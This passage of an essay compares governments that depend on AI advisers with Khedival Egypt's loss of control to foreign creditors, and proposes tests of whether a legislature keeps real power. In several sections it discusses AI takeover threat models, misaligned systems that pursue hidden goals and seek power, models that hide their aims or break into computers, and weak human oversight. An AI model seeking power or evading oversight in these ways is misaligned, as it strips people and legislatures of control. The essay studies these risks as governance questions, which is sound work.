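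Ismail lost his throne after dismissing his European ministers, whereas the Pentagon could dismiss Anthropic and carry on. But the Pentagon is an unusually powerful customer with other suppliers, and Anthropic refused only two uses of its product, which is much less than telling a government what to do.

Power might also shift to the officials who configure a system. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents shift power within an organisation to whoever sets their objectives and permissions. He is writing about businesses and has not yet tested the idea, but it is plausible for a ministry too. An official who tells a benefits system to treat one missed appointment as a refusal to work could affect thousands of claimants without any minister noticing.

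Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a more extreme version, in which a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put his directives first. The legislature would then lose control to its own government, so Egypt's loss of control to foreign creditors is only a partial guide. The Chamber's attempt in 1882 to take control of half the budget from the Council of Ministers is a better precedent than anything Cromer did.

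A third candidate is a misaligned system, meaning one whose aims differ from those its makers intended. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sets out the conditions for such systems to take power, including that some pursue goals, that people have too little control over those goals, and that the goals make power worth seeking. He considers the existing arguments speculative. Egypt's debt crisis can't help settle this, because Baring's ambitions aren't evidence of whether a machine would have any.

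Medieval Egypt is a closer parallel. In the thirteenth century Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought about a thousand Turkic boys to train as Mamluks, slave-soldiers who converted to Islam and received their freedom and land after training. He died during a crusader invasion that his Mamluks helped defeat. His son threatened to purge their commanders, and the Mamluks killed the son in May 1250. They put al-Salih's widow on the throne and later named a boy from the old dynasty as nominal sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt and Syria for 267 years.

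The dynasty had chosen, trained and rewarded the Mamluks for their loyalty, but the threat to dismiss them provoked a coup. They were the army, so they could take power without a foreign fleet. The Pentagon could safely dismiss Anthropic as a supplier because American soldiers did not work for the company. However, the Mamluks were men who feared for their lives, and their revolt is not evidence that an AI system would have a similar motive.

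Finally, an AI-run government may have no equivalent of Cromer, as in the unplanned loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that one party can lose control without another gaining it, and that several can lose it at once. In Egypt, most of what the Khedive lost went to the British. The Capitulations were an exception, since they limited both the Khedive and Cromer, and none of the governments that benefited ran the country. But Egypt could negotiate with those governments, and the treaty of 1937 ended the Capitulations. If a country's markets, tax offices and ministries all ran on AI systems that adjusted to one another, there might be no one to negotiate with.

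| Who has real authority | Closest historical case | How well it fits | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | The Controllers and Cromer | Well, if the government cannot switch supplier | What happens when a government refuses the company's terms |
| Officials who configure the system | Ministers against the Chamber, 1882 | Partly, since control stays inside the state | Records of who sets the system's instructions |
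| A misaligned system | The Mamluks | Poorly, since its motives are unknown | Tests for hidden goals |
| Nobody | The Capitulations | Very poorly | Outcomes that everyone wants to change and nobody can |

Evidence for one of these risks is not evidence for another. The Pentagon dispute shows that a supplier can build limits into its model, but it does not make a misaligned system more likely. A laboratory test that caught a model pursuing a hidden goal would not show that its maker wanted to run a government. Changing supplier might free a ministry from a company's terms, but it would do little to stop officials from configuring the new system in the same way.

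### The fleets

Britain and France backed the Controllers, and Britain had an army in Egypt when Cherif and Abbas gave way, but an AI company has no army. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which compares the powers of people, states, businesses and AI systems, lists the military and police under the state. A parliament can reject an AI system's budget without risking a bombardment, and the state can cut off a data centre's electricity.

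This difference is a strong reason to expect the AI case to be milder. Foreign advice was weak without force behind it, as the Ottoman government showed in the 1850s.

The Ottoman ministers could do without the advice they received. A ministry that can no longer calculate pensions without an AI system would find it much harder to ignore that system, even though nobody is threatening the ministry.

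The difference is also smaller for a country that rents its AI from abroad. Carvalho describes a scenario in which AI companies become partnerships with the state and part of the security establishment, mainly in the United States and China. A small country in a dispute with such a company might then also face a foreign government. Egypt is a considerably better comparison for that country than for the United States.

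### The legal claims

Malet could argue in 1882 that Egypt had no right to change the Control without Britain's consent. An AI system has no such claim, so a legislature can stop using it without breaking a promise to it, though the legislature might owe the system's supplier money under a contract. This makes an AI system legally easier to abandon than the Control was.

Both sides can see the limits of a legal claim, as they could with the sultan's list of assigned taxes, but no decree would list the decisions an AI system influences. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system may have more technical access than anyone authorised, or may influence the person who has the right to decide. A legislature that wanted to take back control might therefore not know which powers it had lost.

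*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI's power neither comes from the law nor needs its authorisation, and that states will become less and less able to govern it. The Pentagon case is evidence against this, at least for now. The judges applied a 2018 law to the way a company had trained its model, and the department continued removing the model from its systems. A court cannot order an AI system to pay damages, but it still has authority over the company that makes it.

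### The limited aim

The creditors wanted their money back, so their demands were fairly predictable and a compromise was possible. In 1880 they settled for 4 per cent.

Bales makes a similar distinction between AI systems with narrow and broad goals. A stock-trading system with a narrow goal might have to advise on a single trade within the next minute. One with a broad goal might try to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method. The first has little reason to control a country, but the second could always use more resources, so no repayment would be enough.

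AI systems with narrow goals should be easier to live with than creditors were, but systems with broad goals could be much worse. A company is somewhere in between, because it can accept a price for this year's service but will want another payment next year. Bales regards whether AI systems' goals will be narrow or broad as an open empirical question, and adds that many systems with narrow goals might together reduce human influence without any of them trying to.

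Egypt also shows the risk of relying on an aim that seems limited at first. Britain meant its occupation to be temporary, but it soon wanted to protect the Suez Canal as well, and it still controlled Egypt's defence after 1922.

### The missing electorate

The Khedive was unelected, so he had no voters to support him against Cromer. An elected government can appeal to the public, and the public can remove it if it gives up too much control.

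Public criticism also gives rulers information. The German sociologist Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, argues that an absolute monarch is in a sense the most helpless of rulers, because he learns what is happening only from his own officials. When Frederick the Great of Prussia ordered the abolition of serfdom, his officials ignored him. A constitutional king can often control his experts better, because others criticise them in public. By the same reasoning, a minister with an opposition and a free press is harder to mislead than Tewfik was.

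This helps less if voters get their views from the same systems as the minister. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives the example of someone who submits a public comment on a policy after a conversation with an AI assistant. Without their noticing, the conversation has pushed them towards putting economic needs before environmental protection, or the reverse. They can still submit any comment they like, but the one they send may no longer reflect their values. Voters might likewise lose some of their influence even though they can still vote.

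Elections could also make a government more dependent on AI. If a system pays pensions on time and its replacement would not, few ministers will want to switch it off in an election year.

### Can people replace the adviser?

People can change an AI system's instructions, retrain it, go back to an older version or buy another. Egyptians had no comparable power over Cromer and had to wait for Britain to replace him, which it did in 1907 with Gorst, who interfered less. This control over AI gives people a large advantage over the Khedive, but it may not last.

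Weber observed that a well-organised bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who takes charge of it. An occupying enemy only has to change the top officials. Bismarck, who had made his fellow ministers completely dependent on him, was surprised when they carried on calmly after he resigned. But Weber also thought that people could not do without the bureaucracy, because there would be chaos if it stopped working and the public could hardly improvise a substitute.

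Replacing an AI supplier may be like replacing Bismarck. The Pentagon told Anthropic to hand its work over to another provider rather than to people. A government could change supplier every two years and still become steadily less able to work without AI. It would not depend on any one company, but it would have to accept any condition that all the suppliers insisted on.

Retraining similarly depends on human skill. If a tax office asks its supplier to correct a system that is too lenient with large companies, someone at the office must be able to tell whether the new version is better. If the last experienced inspectors have retired, the office has to accept the supplier's word or rely on another system's evaluation.

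### Does the comparison prove too much?

Dependence on experts does not by itself make a government's authority nominal. Ministers relied on experts long before AI, and few health ministers could design a vaccination programme themselves, yet modern governments have still had real authority.

Weber writes that a political master facing trained officials is always "a dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a king, a parliament or the whole people. But he denies that officials gain power simply by being indispensable. If they did, he argues, slaves would have been powerful in every economy that relied on their labour. The Mamluks had once been slaves and did take power, but they also had weapons and commanders.

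In Weber's account, rulers can usually replace an inconvenient official because other people want his job. They also set experts against one another in councils so that none can dominate. Parliaments investigate, and officials resist this because they prefer a badly informed parliament.

Some of these checks would be weaker with AI. A ministry may have hundreds of candidates for a senior post but only a few suppliers of advanced AI. AI systems serving together on a council may also make the same errors. An AI system has no career to protect, so a minister cannot control it with the prospect of promotion.

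Central banks are a harder case for the comparison, because legislatures have deliberately given them real authority. Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy even when this will cause inflation later, so they let independent experts set monetary policy. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such delegation works because the legislature can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. The bank publishes minutes of its meetings, its leaders testify, and politicians choose their successors.

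These checks normally fail separately. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can still question the governor, and if they dislike the answers, they can wait and appoint someone else. But all of the checks require overseers who can tell good work from bad. Rost argues that if an adviser were far more capable than its overseers, they could not follow its reasons, judge its answers or know when to dismiss it, so the checks would fail together.

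Rost also names constitutional courts as bodies to which democracies delegate, although he does not analyse how legislatures supervise them. Courts fit his account less well, since a legislature normally cannot remove judges over a ruling it dislikes. But it can read the judges' reasons and sometimes change the law or the constitution in response.

In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they received warnings about its limitations and it did not determine the sentence. Later research found it no more accurate than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Judges could treat it as advice because they could still sentence people without it.

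How well a legislature can supervise AI will also depend on how soon mistakes become visible. Legislators can see that inflation is 6 per cent when the target is 2 without understanding the central bank's models. Mistakes in flood defences are harder to see. Suppose an AI system designs a barrier that should fail in only one year out of 100, but the true rate is one in 50. The barrier would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting 20 years without a failure, compared with 82 per cent if it were as good as promised, so the legislature would learn very little from a clean 20-year record.

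Rost's conclusions are about a single system far more capable than any human institution, and he accepts that some of them might change if several systems checked one another. With less capable systems, or in work where errors soon become obvious, delegating to AI may be no more dangerous than delegating to a central bank. The objection therefore refutes the claim that relying on AI advice is enough to make a government's authority nominal, but it doesn't show that a government has real authority when it can neither judge the advice nor manage without it.

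The other half of the objection is that constitutional monarchs sign laws they did not write, yet many of their countries are free and well governed. But a British king's power passed to ministers whom an elected parliament can remove, while much of the Khedive's passed to a consul-general whom only London could remove. Whether the loss of power does harm depends largely on who gains it and whom they answer to. Citizens usually gain a say when a king loses power to a parliament, but they would lose some of their say if a parliament lost control to an AI company.

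### Is nominal sovereignty always a loss?

Bales distinguishes power over people, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things, such as getting food or building a good life. Gaining illegitimate power over someone always takes power from that person, but a gain in power to do things can be shared. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may become rich and also enable millions of other people to do more.

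A ruler can therefore lose control over officials and still be able to do more. The sultan lost control over the officials who collected his assigned revenues, but he could borrow more cheaply and used some of the money to build railways. A legislature might make a similar exchange. Suppose an AI system cut the time needed to decide a disability claim from eight months to eight days. Claimants could plan their lives better, and ministers could help more people with the same budget. But if legislators could no longer work out how to change who qualifies, they would have lost influence over the policy. Bales calls losing influence over the shape of society "disenfranchisement", and it can happen while people's daily lives improve.

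Even power over other people is not always harmful. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. Because the players have agreed to this and the coach uses the power for their benefit, it would be odd to say the coach disempowers them.

The Controllers' power is harder to judge. Their budget and tax reforms reduced what both the government and the villagers had to pay. Bales considers the view that power that benefits people does not dominate them, whatever the motive. He prefers the view that it can still dominate them if the powerful are not acting for their sake, though the benefits may outweigh this harm. The Controllers were trying to help Egypt partly so that it could pay its creditors, so by his standard lower taxes do not show that Egyptians were free from domination. Much the same would be true of an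 AI company that improved public services to keep a contract.

Who loses power also matters. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's. When Ismail lost control of the treasury, villagers who had never had any say over it lost little. The Chamber's defeat in 1882 was a greater loss to Egyptians because the Chamber, though made up mostly of notables, had been trying to put public spending to a vote.

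## Which powers would a legislature have to keep?

The Egyptian deputies of 1882 asked for one power, a vote on half of the budget. A modern legislature already votes on the budget, but if it relied on an AI adviser, it would need five other powers for that vote to count. It would have to be able to dismiss the adviser, obtain information the adviser did not supply, draft and cost its own alternative, bear the consequences of refusing, and draw on revenue that nobody else can cut off.

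The main reason for choosing these powers is that the Khedive lacked most of them and the sultan kept several. Others might choose differently. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not disempower people, because they may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. That list omits information and money, and Egypt's and the sultan's creditors relied heavily on both.

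### How could anyone measure these powers?

Gladstone thought foreign intervention had reached the heart of Egypt when the country lost the right to dismiss its Controllers. Anyone can check the legal right to dismiss an AI system by reading the contract. A ministry's practical ability to use that right depends on how long it would need to replace the system, and the best way to find out is to move one real service to another supplier, or back to people, and time it. If the finance ministry signed the contract, parliament can remove the system only by passing a law or cutting the ministry's funding.

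A legislature could make dismissal the default by appointing an AI system for a fixed term. Rost describes the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. If an AI system's contract lapsed every two years unless members voted to renew it, its supporters would have to make the case for keeping it. But members would probably renew it every time if pension payments would stop without it.

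To test parliament's power over information, an auditor could take the twenty largest estimates ministers gave it in a year and count how many a person had also worked out from the original records before seeing the AI system's answer. Egypt's ministers would have scored close to zero in 1880, since they had no figures of their own that the creditors would believe.

Parliament could test its ability to write alternatives to government bills by picking one bill at random each year. Its own staff would have six weeks to draft a version with a different aim and a credible cost estimate, without using the ministry's system. Counting amendments would be easier but less useful, because many amendments change only a few words.

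A ministry could test whether it could cope with a refusal by running one benefits office for a week with the AI system switched off and counting how many payments went out on time. Rost's framework similarly requires that the rest of the government be able to function if the institution it relies on fails or has to be deactivated. For a bill, the equivalent is to write down before the vote what will happen the next morning if members reject it.

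Revenue is the easiest to measure. A finance ministry can calculate the largest payer's share of its income and how many months it could pay its staff if that payer left. A government that borrows every year should do the same for its lenders, because European governments sometimes blocked the sultan's loans until he met another demand.

### Why does counting overrides mislead?

Counting how often officials reject the system's advice would be simpler, and some regulators have encouraged this. European and British data protection authorities have warned in guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often (cited in Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

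But officials may rarely reject advice because it is good, because they do not read the files, or because they fear what would happen next. In these three invented ministries, officials reject 20 recommendations out of 1,000, all of them mistaken:

| Why officials reject so few | Mistaken recommendations | Mistakes officials noticed | Recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is good | 22 | 20 | 20 |
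| They do not read most files | 150 | 20 | 20 |
| They fear the fallback | 150 | 130 | 20 |

Ordinary records would show only the last column. A ministry would have to rework a random sample by hand to estimate how many recommendations were mistaken. It could learn what officials had noticed by asking them to note confidentially, before approving each recommendation, whether they thought it was right. In the ministry that fears the fallback, officials approved 110 recommendations they believed were wrong.

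A high override rate can mislead too. Green reports that American judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. They were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. An official with an override quota could meet it by rejecting trivial recommendations.

An override does not always show that the person who made it was free to choose. Egypt's ministers overruled the Controllers on army pay in 1881 because they feared the colonels more than the Controllers.

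Rost gives a modern example in which the cause of a successful objection is unclear. If national parliaments holding a third of the allocated votes object to a draft EU law within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the draft but may then keep it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a draft on the right to collective action, and the Commission withdrew it, citing a lack of support among the member states' governments. A count of successful objections would include this one, although it may have made no difference.

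### The tests applied to four cases

All the entries below are judgements. The last column describes an imagined parliament in a rich democracy that uses a commercial AI tool to draft some bills, still employs human drafters, and is funded by ordinary taxes.

| Could it... | Khedive, 1880 | Khedive, 1894 | Sultan, 1890 | Parliament with an AI drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dismiss the adviser? | No; only London and Paris could | No; Cromer answered to London | Partly; his ministers, but not the bondholders' council | Yes, if it holds the contract |
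| get other information? | Barely | Partly, from officials loyal to him | Mostly; his commissioner could examine the agency's books | Mostly, though ministries hold much of the data |
| draft and cost an alternative? | No | Partly; ministers could draft, but the Financial Adviser could block spending | Yes, outside the assigned revenues | Yes for drafting, partly for costing |
| bear the consequences of refusing? | No | No | Partly; not if he repudiated the decree | Yes, while it keeps its drafters |
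| rely on secure revenue? | Partly; about half went to creditors | Barely, apart from the religious endowments | Mostly | Yes |

The judgement about whether Tewfik could have refused in 1880 is uncertain because he hardly tried, so it rests mainly on what had happened to his father. Abbas might have been given a "partly" for 1893, when he removed a prime minister who stayed out of office for almost three years, but in January 1894 he gave in within a week. The judgement about the sultan's revenue is also debatable, since historians estimate the agency's share at anywhere from about an eighth to a third.

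The power to refuse is probably the most important of the five. Ismail's legal right to dismiss his European ministers did him little good because he could not use it and stay in power. The other powers help largely by making refusal less risky. A parliament with its own costed bill loses little by rejecting the ministry's, and a government with secure revenue can get through a bad year that follows a refusal.

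The imagined parliament does well, as expected, because it has handed over only some of its drafting. But its position could get worse without a vote. If its drafters retired and nobody replaced them, it would keep all its formal powers but lose its ability to write an alternative and much of its ability to refuse.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. Those people must also be able to override the output or stop the system.

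Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a person must be able to overrule the system, not just be present. But a regulator can see little more than whether an organisation appointed someone and trained them. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI assistance, though presumably most of the clinicians could have rejected the advice.

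These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, for example in courts, hiring or education, to 2 December 2027. The original date for most high-risk uses was 2 August 2026. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. Systems for public authorities that are already in use when the duties begin need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then.

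Article 14 may not cover a parliament's drafting tool. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples from courts and elections. It lists a system that drafts a judge's reasoning as high-risk and one that monitors elected officials' proposals and amendments for information as not high-risk. It gives no example of a system that drafts legislation, so such a system probably falls outside this category, even though a judge would later have to apply the law it drafted.

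The Article is also designed for people who handle individual outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the usual distinction between a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, one "on the loop", who intervenes in exceptional cases, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A legislature would normally be over the loop.

Article 14 helps somewhat with information, since it requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits. Its strictest rule covers certain remote biometric systems, such as those that identify people by face. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border agencies. The Article also gives officials a technical means of refusing, but an office that stops its system still needs another way to pay claims.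 It does not address whether a legislature can replace the supplier, write an alternative or protect its revenue.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Such evaluators could give the public a source of information about AI systems other than the companies' own staff.

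How much evaluators can achieve will depend on the terms of their appointment. The sultan's commissioner could read the OPDA's books but had no power over its decisions. The Controllers in Cairo had more influence, partly because the Egyptian government could not dismiss them and they could publish what they liked. An evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss would be in a weaker position than either.

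Even a fully independent evaluator would help with only one of the five powers, and only in part. She might discover that a model hides its aims or breaks into other computers, but she would not normally check whether its estimate of a country's pension costs was right. She would not help a parliament replace the system, write its own bill, manage after a refusal or secure its revenue. Her warnings might, however, tell members when they should refuse.

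On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditors might produce useful information, but the overseer would answer to the president. The accord itself gives Congress none of the five powers, and Congress would probably have to ask the executive or the companies for the auditors' findings.

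### Fiscal offices, research services and staff who can take over

Independent fiscal offices and parliamentary research services do more to inform a legislature and help it write alternatives. The US Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created in 1974, estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. A member can therefore learn what a proposal would cost without relying on the president's figures.

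These bodies still need data and models. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has a legal right to government information, but it relies on tax and benefits departments for parts of its forecasts. If the office and those departments used the same AI model, the office would repeat many of the departments' mistakes. Such bodies are also easy to cut. In 1995, Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on scientific questions.

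A fiscal office cannot dismiss a ministry's supplier, keep a service running after a refusal or stop a large taxpayer from leaving. Staff who can do the work without the AI system would help considerably with the first two. For example, a ministry could keep enough trained staff to process a tenth of its benefit claims by hand every month. It would quickly find out if its procedures had stopped working without AI, and it would have people who could train others in an emergency. This would be expensive, because most of the time those staff would be doing work a machine could do more cheaply.

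A ministry might instead pay its AI supplier to keep people in reserve. Bauer worries that a client cannot tell whether these people are competent. He studies contracts in which the supplier promises a payment if the work fails and the client can prove it. A supplier with poor staff would have to pay more often, so it should be less willing to make the promise.

The payment has to be larger than the loss because the client won't be able to prove every failure. If it can prove a share θ of them, the payment must be at least the loss divided by θ for the client to break even on average. If θ is 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, the minimum payment is 1.25 times the loss. If the client checks the work with the same underlying AI model and so misses half the failures it could otherwise prove, θ falls to 0.4 and the minimum rises to 2.5 times the loss.

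Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual damage. Bauer argues that they might accept it as protection for the client's interest in having skilled people available, but he knows of no court that has done so. He runs a compliance firm, and he chose the model's main values to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data. A government would have a more basic problem, because money from the supplier a year later would not pay this month's pensions.

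None of the measures here, including reserve staff, would protect a government's revenue. A sovereign wealth fund like Norway's could support the budget for a time if a large AI company left, but the government would have to build it up beforehand.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can lend legitimacy to systems that nobody controls. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some leave the final decision to human discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that most evidence shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these rules require, and that the rules then reassure the public and make flawed systems easier to adopt.

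The rules can also shift the blame. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the police who used it, and so did the police chief, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers investigated badly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system. The Controllers in Egypt benefited similarly when their decisions went out under Riaz's name.

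Green finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS, which upheld the sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the program. Green argues that there is no reason to use an algorithm that may never change a decision, and that if it does change decisions, human discretion has not removed the worry about the algorithm's quality.

One reply is that better design could make oversight work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues for improving the overseer's screen and the design of the job. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) summarises research on two further factors, the overseer's characteristics and working environment. Green agrees that some improvement is likely, and he cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

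But he doubts that design can solve the whole problem. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it performs better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it, which can be harder than the original task. Better checking also wouldn't fix a system that should not exist. If police use facial recognition for unjust surveillance, an officer who catches every false match makes that surveillance more accurate.

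Article 14 partly addresses Green's complaint about nominal oversight because it requires people who can override the system. According to Bauer, the Commission's draft guidelines add that a supplier cannot escape the high-risk rules by inserting a person who is unable to overturn the output. This formally closes the loophole, but inspectors will still find it much easier to check training records than to find out whether anyone can spot a mistake.

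Liability law might address the complaint about blame. *Trust and Transparency in AI* reports an argument that courts could treat a system as a defective product if people cannot oversee it effectively. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, let courts presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A supplier facing such a claim would find it harder to blame the official who approved the output.

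Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, that the algorithm is reliable, and that experiments support any human oversight the agency proposes. It would then have to publish the report and win approval through a public, democratic review. For decisions that need a lot of individual judgement, Green would keep people in charge by default.

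This would let the public refuse a system while that is still easy, before an office has lost the staff who could work without it. It would work less well for a system that had been running for ten years. The reviewers would also need to be able to judge the agency's evidence. If the agency's AI supplier had designed the experiments and nobody in parliament could repeat them, members would be approving the report much as Tewfik approved the Law of Liquidation.
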